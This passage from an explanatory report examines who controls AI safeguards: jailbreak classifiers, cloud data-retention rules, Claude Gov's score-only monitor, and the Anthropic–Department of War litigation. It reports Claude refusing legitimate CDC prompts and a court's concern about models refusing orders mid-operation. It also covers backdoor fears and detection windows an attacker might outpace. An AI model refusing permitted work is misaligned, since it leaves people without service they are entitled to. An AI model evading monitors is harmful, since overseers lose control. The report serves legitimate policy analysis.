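Anthropic's main technical change was the new classifier, which targets the technique in the Amazon report. Amazon's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose partial failure had led another part of the government to act. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

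Anthropic also committed to giving selected government agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of these commitments extend earlier cooperation, and Anthropic does not describe any of them as a condition of getting its models back.

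Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

Based on Anthropic's description, the June technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since it apparently took little skill to use. A shared scale would have given the company and the government a common way to argue about the order, though it would not have prevented it.

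For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

### A government's power over a served model

The government could end access for users everywhere by instructing only Anthropic, without identifying the users or finding copies of the weights. Anthropic could disable the service, and AWS, which was selling access to the same models, revoked access at Anthropic's request.

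The order had a much wider effect than its wording required because Anthropic's account checks did not establish nationality. A host that had verified everyone's citizenship could have complied more narrowly, but only by collecting sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong. Operators that had built products on Fable also lost the model for more than two weeks, regardless of their own records.

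This power depends on central hosting, and the same order for gpt-oss would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Even for Fable, the order removed only one source of the reported capability, because the other models that could produce the same results remained available.

The suspension also gave the government leverage over the safeguards. Fable returned with a stricter classifier, developed in close cooperation with officials, and a promise of earlier government testing. The government got these changes without a public rule on how strong a filter must be. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to agree to requests it might otherwise contest.

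### How Amazon Bedrock's rules changed

AWS sells access to Claude in two ways. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic handles the stored data as it does for direct customers. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for models from many developers. AWS hosts those models, and it changed its rules on who receives customers' requests twice in 2026.

Before June, requests and answers on Bedrock stayed within AWS's systems, and model developers never received them. This was one of the main reasons banks, hospitals and European companies used Bedrock. They could rely on their existing contract with AWS without approving each model developer separately.

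That arrangement ended when Fable 5 launched on 9 June. To use the model, AWS required customers to opt in to sharing their requests and its answers with Anthropic, which wanted them kept for 30 days and available for human review. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary".

In a critique published that week, Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this removed the main reason for using Bedrock. It also noted that AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that stored data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested that both could be true if the files stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. The difference matters less to a hospital or bank than it may appear, because another company can read its confidential material either way.

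Critics also objected to how AWS introduced the rule. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. The option went live at the same time as the model, so security teams had no time to prepare. AWS had a control that let an organisation forbid sharing, but Securosis says AWS had not published the instructions at launch.

The sharing requirement was still in force on 5 July, after Fable's return. AWS had replaced the requirement by 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out. Under the new rule, AWS stored the requests and answers for up to 30 days, its own staff did any human review, and Anthropic did not receive the content. By late November, the same rule covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

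The new rule has four settings. The strictest, "none", forbids storage. The next, "default", accepts the model's usual policy, and "aws_review" also allows review by AWS staff. The fourth, the old sharing option, was the most permissive. It still exists but no longer causes AWS to share anything. Each model has a minimum setting, and a request succeeds only if the customer's setting is at least that permissive.

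For example, the pharmacy chain could choose "none" for its whole account and "aws_review" for one project that its programmers use. The programmers could then use Fable, but Bedrock would reject a Fable request from the website's assistant in another project. Claude Opus 4.8 would work in both projects, and AWS would store nothing from it, because "aws_review" only allows storage and Opus 4.8 doesn't require any.

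Three parties therefore control the records on Bedrock. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable, AWS stores and reviews the data, and the operator decides whether to accept those terms or use another model. AWS can exempt particular accounts and models, but only in coordination with the developer.

The change protects confidentiality but reduces how much misuse Anthropic can see. In June, Anthropic had defended 30-day storage partly as a way to study and counter jailbreaks. It no longer receives conversations from Bedrock, so it has to rely on AWS to notice new techniques there. If someone splits a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company has only part of the evidence, and neither can compare all of it unless they share what they find.

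Fable's classifiers and fallback still apply on Bedrock, and at launch customers paid only the Opus price for answers from Opus 4.8. Customers can also add AWS's configurable content filters. Storage rules vary much more between models, as these entries from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and its retention page show.

| Models on Bedrock | What AWS stores for misuse detection | Who may review it |
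|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and AWS staff |
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's models | Not applicable |

Eligible customers can also request zero data retention on OpenAI's closed models. Separately from these rules, AWS may store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities.

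The exemption for OpenAI's open-weight models makes sense even though AWS hosts them too. A storage rule would do little to stop a determined person from misusing gpt-oss, because that person could self-host it. The rule could still catch careless users or stolen accounts, so the exemption gives up some protection.

AWS can also suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. If its systems detect a possible violation, it may email the account's contact address to ask how the customer is using the service. It may then suspend access if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. An operator that never checks that address could therefore lose access over a false alarm.

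### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Storage by AWS did not satisfy every customer. Some banks, law firms and drug companies have strict rules about who may read their documents, and those rules may exclude reviewers at AWS as well as at Anthropic. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers and its cloud partners. Under EFS, the customer holds the stored records and their encryption keys, and automated systems search a rolling window of traffic.

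When the system finds a worrying pattern, it notifies the customer, whose own staff investigate. If a thief stole one of the pharmacy chain's API keys and used it for a hacking campaign, the system might detect the pattern even though each request looked ordinary. It would then create a report that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The report contains none of the requests or answers, but the chain's security team can look those up in its own storage and cancel the key.

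Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people trained for this, but a smaller company may not, so its alerts could go unread. The article also notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is, so customers can't judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

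Misuse is harder to prevent when the customer itself is responsible, because its staff have little reason to stop an operation they are running. Limiting the programme to eligible organisations reduces this risk, and Fable's classifiers still check each request, but both could miss a dishonest team within a respectable company.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI proposes a different division of control for its own API. The proposed system, Private Safety Processing, also searches for patterns across conversations that OpenAI's staff can't read. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations.

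OpenAI's design is more useful against a dishonest customer, because someone outside the customer's company learns of the problem. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without reading the evidence, and a wrongly accused customer may have to give up some confidentiality to prove its innocence. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

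EFS entered public beta in November. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), it is available through Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. Which company operates the detection depends on the route. A security chief at the bank Wells Fargo said in September that the bank keeps its data and "Anthropic operates the detection". On Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, however, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

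The rollout was therefore still incomplete in early December 2026, so AWS let eligible customers use Fable without any stored records until 31 December. Until then, they have more privacy than EFS will give them but less protection against misuse that develops over many requests.

AWS has also extended Bedrock into customers' buildings. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that customers can run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS installs and operates. The customer provides the space and power, and the equipment processes requests on site. Anthropic has no access to the content. Because AWS manages the infrastructure, this is closer to cloud resale than to self-hosting.

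### Filters on Microsoft's and Google's clouds

Microsoft gives itself a larger role in filtering than AWS does. Its 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure described filters that checked requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filters rated content in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocked anything rated medium or high. Customers could make the filters stricter or allow medium-rated content without Microsoft's approval, but they had to apply for approval to turn the filters off completely.

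The customer's software receives a notification when a filter blocks something, so the operator can show its own message or investigate. Customers with sensitive data could apply to Microsoft for an exemption from the data storage and human review used to monitor for repeated abuse. OpenAI receives none of the traffic and has no say over an individual customer's filter settings.

Google left more of the choice to customers. Its 2025 documentation for Gemini on Google Cloud let them set thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, or turn those four filters off. The four filters were off by default for newer Gemini models. Google kept a filter for child sexual abuse material that customers couldn't disable. It also ran automated checks for abuse, could have staff examine suspicious requests, and could suspend a customer who didn't fix a problem.

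Under these default settings, a pharmacy chain using an OpenAI model on Azure had filters in all four categories, while one using a recent Gemini model on Google Cloud relied mostly on Gemini's training for equivalent protection. Google's approach suits a hospital or a novelist whose legitimate work involves violence or sex, while Microsoft's gives more protection to operators who never adjust the settings.

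Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so this arrangement is closer to a developer's own API than to resale. Google is a reseller when it offers Claude. For models such as Fable, Anthropic requires Google Cloud customers to allow data storage, and the stored data stays with Google. On Microsoft's Foundry service, customers choose the storage setting for each Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention needs a separate subscription to use these models.

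### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli military unit

A host can also cut off a customer without a request from the model's developer or a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain services, including some cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

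Microsoft said it had not read the customer's content. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A host can therefore sometimes enforce its terms without access to a customer's conversations, because it has records of what the customer bought and how much it used.

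But the case also shows that this kind of enforcement can come late. Microsoft acted after journalists published their findings, and none of its automated systems had stopped the project. It disabled only some services and continued other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Microsoft could close its own service, but it could not control what the unit did with the data on another company's machines.

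### Control of each layer

The following table covers the usual arrangements. Individual contracts can differ, and "customer" means the operator whose business has the account.

| Layer | Developer's own API | Cloud resale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in safeguards | Developer | Developer |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer | Host, sometimes with classifiers from the developer |
| Permission to relax those filters | Developer | Host or developer, depending on the model; the customer for some settings |
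| System prompt and extra checks | Customer | Customer, sometimes with tools from the host |
| Stored records | Developer, or the customer under EFS | Host, or the customer under EFS |
| Review of flagged activity | Developer, or the customer under EFS | Host, or the customer under EFS |
| Suspension of an account | Developer | Host |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer, including on a government's order | Host, including at the developer's request |

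## Who controls a model on a government's closed network?

When a cloud company resells a model, the developer can ask the company to withdraw it, as Anthropic asked AWS to do during the export-control suspension of June 2026. On a closed government network, the developer may have no way to filter requests or stop the model. The details of such arrangements are usually secret, but many became public through the lawsuits that followed when the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026.

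The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Summary judgment decides a case without a trial, on facts that neither side genuinely disputes. Anthropic supplied much of the technical evidence and had an interest in showing how little control it had, but the government did not rebut that evidence.

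### Claude Gov's three layers

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further role in the deployment.

The first layer of protection is alignment training, which makes a model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Its effects are in the weights, so they are present wherever the model runs.

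The second is a monitor that only records a risk score for each prompt, which is less than the real-time safeguards on Anthropic's commercial service do. It can't block a prompt or affect the model's answer, and Anthropic can't access the scores.

The third layer is a usage policy. The department's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the department uses the model.

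Suppose an analyst breaks the policy by asking Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans from their phone locations. The monitor may record a high score, but the prompt still reaches the model, and nobody at Anthropic finds out. The department or its contractor could investigate if either reads the scores. Otherwise the only obstacle is the model's training, and the model may not have the information to determine whether the people are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search.

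The department did not at first see the policy as a danger. While the restrictions were in force, one of its agencies granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Refused prompts at the CDC

Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using a commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. An agency that studies outbreaks has good reasons to ask questions that might look alarming from a member of the public, so safeguards meant for general use can easily obstruct its work.

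Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Judge Lin found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

On a closed network, a developer can't itself fix a problem caused by a classifier or by the model's training. It has to advise whoever runs the serving software or supply another model.

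### The dispute over two prohibited uses

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

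Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the refusal partly on how the models behave. He told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In surveillance work, Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough.

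The department objected to letting a vendor decide how it could use Claude. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to lift its restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

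Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The agencies could comply without Anthropic's help. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Department of War, which relied on Claude more heavily, gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

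### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could "drift", meaning get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways to gain access or control).

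The evidence in the California case contradicted most of this. Deployed Claude models can't change or degrade on their own. After delivery, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. It also can't send out a patch, as an ordinary software company would, so to change anything it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

The new model then has to pass tests run by cloud providers and the department. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

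By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models honest before delivering them.

Testing can reduce that worry but can't eliminate it, because a test reveals only the behaviour that its prompts happen to bring out. If a new version wrongly refused one request in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 test prompts would all miss the fault is

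$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

A fault that appeared only in an unusual situation, such as a particular kind of military operation, could be even harder to find. But this applies to both accidental and deliberate faults in every developer's models, so it is not a particular reason to exclude Anthropic.

Michael cited two conversations as signs that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said that in one of them, a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond the usage policy.

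The other conversation was between an Anthropic executive and a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. A real-time approval rule could still have delayed an operation, but only if the department chose to obey it, since Anthropic had no means of making Claude wait for approval.

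### OpenAI's agreement with the department

On the day the department broke with Anthropic, it reached a deal to use OpenAI's models in classified environments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer keeps much more of the serving stack. OpenAI agreed that the department may use its models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI also set out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

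The deployment is cloud-only, so OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safety stack, including classifiers it can update, and says it has full discretion over the stack. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved. OpenAI does not supply models without safety training.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
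|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Platforms of Anthropic's partners | Cloud only, not on edge devices |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't access | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's staff | Answer feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers take part |
| Contract | Two uses prohibited outright | All lawful purposes, with conditions on weapons and surveillance |
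| Basis for this account | Court evidence that the government did not rebut | OpenAI's own announcement |

OpenAI argued that these measures made its red lines more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. It said other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov supports part of this criticism. If someone asked an OpenAI model to profile thousands of Americans, a classifier could in principle detect and stop the request.

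It is less clear how well this would work for the uses in dispute. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only deployment rules one out. That is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less so for one that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could still choose its targets. Protection would then depend on the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

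In the contract text that OpenAI published, the sentence on autonomous weapons bars its system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this reading for at least the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites with a date, January 2023.

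On 2 March, the two sides tightened the surveillance clause by adding a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The ban covers the use of personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

A classifier might not enforce this reliably. A request to match a list of phone numbers to home addresses may look the same whether the people live in Ohio or abroad, and it may not show whether the surveillance is intentional. Cleared staff who know a project's purpose could judge better, but OpenAI does not say how much of the traffic they can read.

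Amodei was much harsher in an internal memo that the news site The Information published in early March. He reportedly dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo within hours of the department's break with his own company, as a rival took up the work.

Outsiders can't settle the argument. They can read the clauses OpenAI has published, but not the full contract, and they can't test the classifiers or find out what happens when one flags a request. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but the public might never learn of a breach because the work is classified. The evidence about Claude Gov is stronger because the government had a strong incentive to challenge it in court and conceded the main technical points.

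### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One, a 2010 law known as section 3252, lets the department exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

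Under section 3252, the danger must come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, build harmful functions into it or otherwise undermine it. The court in California set aside the designation under this law. Anthropic had no access to a deployed model, so it could not sabotage one during an operation. It might in theory have tampered with a model before delivery, but the government offered no evidence of this beyond its claim that it could not trust the company.

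Judge Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April several agencies were discussing or starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, but found the sweeping penalties illegal.

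On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even without malice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

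Anthropic had also told the court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The department would eventually have to replace a static model, and Anthropic would decide how to train the replacement.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A trained refusal could have this effect without any remote access. If Claude Gov declined an order during an operation, nobody at Anthropic would have made that decision at the time or be able to reverse it. The majority also held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude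 separately.

The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technical facts than their results suggest. Judge Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the department was already using, while the D.C. Circuit majority considered the versions that would replace it. The majority was right that a developer keeps influence over those later versions, but this influence is much weaker than a kill switch because the department can test each new version and decline to install it. The majority's reasoning also applies to every developer that trains safeguards into its models.

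The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without retaliation from the department, which gave it a large contract. Hegseth acted only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term, so the majority concluded that he excluded it over a contract rather than its opinions. That explanation fits the sequence of events but doesn't account for why the penalties at first extended to agencies and contractors whose work had nothing to do with the military.

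The D.C. Circuit was also more reluctant to question a military judgment. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

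### Judge Henderson's dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read "manipulate" as requiring deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and defended them in negotiations. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. Because she found that the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech question.

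She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice, to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the department's requests, which gives it a more direct way to deny the product's function than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. The department accepted that control from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes", but excluded Anthropic, which had less technical control and refused those terms. This suggests that the dispute was mainly about who had the authority to set limits, and only secondarily about who could enforce them.

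The two rulings are compatible, at least on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But the designation under the 2018 statute still keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain.

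On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. It also says the department skipped the advance notice Congress required. The panel had held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change the secretary's mind.

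Legal commentators have given the petition some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. In the California case, the government had already appealed in April against an earlier, preliminary order.

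### Influence through the next version

A developer with no control over the serving stack can influence a model only through the training it has already done or will do for the next version. Suppose Anthropic decided in June that a model it had delivered in March was too willing to help with surveillance. On its own API, it could add a classifier that covered every customer at once. On the department's network, it would have to train a new version and wait for the department to test and install it. If the testers noticed the change and disliked it, the department could keep using the March model.

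Conversely, if the March model refuses legitimate work, whoever runs the serving software can try a different system prompt, but the department may still need Anthropic to train the refusal out. The department could also keep a static model for years without any loss of quality, while newer models became better at analysing intelligence or finding flaws in software. The D.C. Circuit's phrase about amber describes this disadvantage of declining an upgrade.

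A developer's influence therefore depends on how much the customer wants its next model and how good the alternatives are. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but also that the department had many other vendors. A developer well ahead of its rivals could insist on keeping certain refusals in the model, but one with close competitors would risk losing the customer and any say over how the customer's models behave.

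The exclusion meant that Anthropic would supply no further versions of Claude to the department. The copies already in use could keep running during the 180-day removal period. They would comply or refuse as Anthropic had trained them to, even if the company had since changed its mind about what they should do.

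## Which safeguards survive a change of host?

The safeguards that remain depend on how the new host comes to run the model and what it changes. On a government's closed network, the host runs Claude Gov's weights as Anthropic delivered them. Other hosts retrain a model before using it, and a thief might run a copy the developer never meant to share.

### The same weights on another machine

A model with unchanged weights performs the same calculation on any machine, so a trained refusal should survive a change of host. To check this, researchers need refusals that they can trace to the developer. Chinese models are useful here because they decline political questions that other models answer, and an American host has no obvious reason to block a question about Tiananmen Square. These refusals are censorship rather than protection against misuse, but developers can train both into a model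 in the same way. Whether the censorship persists on a new host is therefore a reasonable guide to whether trained protections against misuse would.

The best-studied case is R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that people who asked DeepSeek's app or website about sensitive topics in China would be disappointed. The report could not show whether the model or the service was responsible, since DeepSeek controlled both.

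Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested the released weights. They gathered questions on sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 prompts that R1 would not answer properly. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these and refused outright in the others. Either way, it skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes first.

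The researchers chose these prompts for their effect on R1, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors such questions. A second test gives a better estimate, using 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on another 20.

The security company CrowdStrike also found refusals in programming tasks. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the company says it ran the raw R1 weights to rule out the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's app or API. According to SecurityBrief UK, R1 refused to write code in about 45% of tests involving Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even though it had planned the code in detail.

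DeepSeek's other models censored far fewer of the same 10,030 prompts. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4%, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored 0.3% or less. The difference would probably be smaller on a random set of political questions, since this set includes only prompts that R1 censored. Still, a host can't assume that one DeepSeek model will refuse the same things as another.

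Naseh and colleagues also compared a local copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with the version on its official website. The local copy clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. The website version was much stricter, though they give no figure. Most of QwQ's restrictions therefore came from something outside the weights and would be lost if the model moved to another host, whereas R1's were in the weights. Someone who used only the two companies' websites could hardly have known that the restrictions had different sources.

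A refusal that survives a change of host can still fail when the new host's customers speak another language or ask for a different kind of task. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. When the researchers translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

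When a model is available through only one service, the form of a refusal gives some clue to its origin. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into errors, prewritten messages and refusals that the model generates. Errors and prewritten messages suggest a filter outside the weights, while generated refusals suggest training, although sometimes the model only lacks information about the politician it was asked about.

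*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error code instead of an answer to some sensitive prompts. The researchers attribute these errors to a filter that intercepts prompts before they reach the model. They had used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' machines. A request sent through an intermediary therefore still passes through the filters of whichever company runs the weights, so buying access this way is not a change of host.

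However, the form of a refusal can mislead readers about its source. R1's outright refusals read just like prewritten messages, yet the downloaded weights produce them. Running the weights on another host is a much better test, but outsiders can't do that with a closed model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between trained behaviour and external filtering in such models "empirically opaque".

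Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. The experiments couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving stack. But the pattern also appeared among open-weight models, so at least some of it may come from the weights and persist when the host changes.

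### Compression, system prompts and new filters

A new host can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 companies in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in late 2025. They point out that hosts may differ in their safety filters and in how they compress the weights. But they measured things such as price, speed and reliability, not refusals.

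Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's website for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve compressed versions without disclosing it. The effect on ability is often small. In tests with conversational games, *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024) found that compression to 8 bits per weight made almost no difference, while 4-bit compression affected small models more than large ones. Scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also varied by about five points depending on how the researchers accessed it, possibly because some hosts did not let them control every setting.

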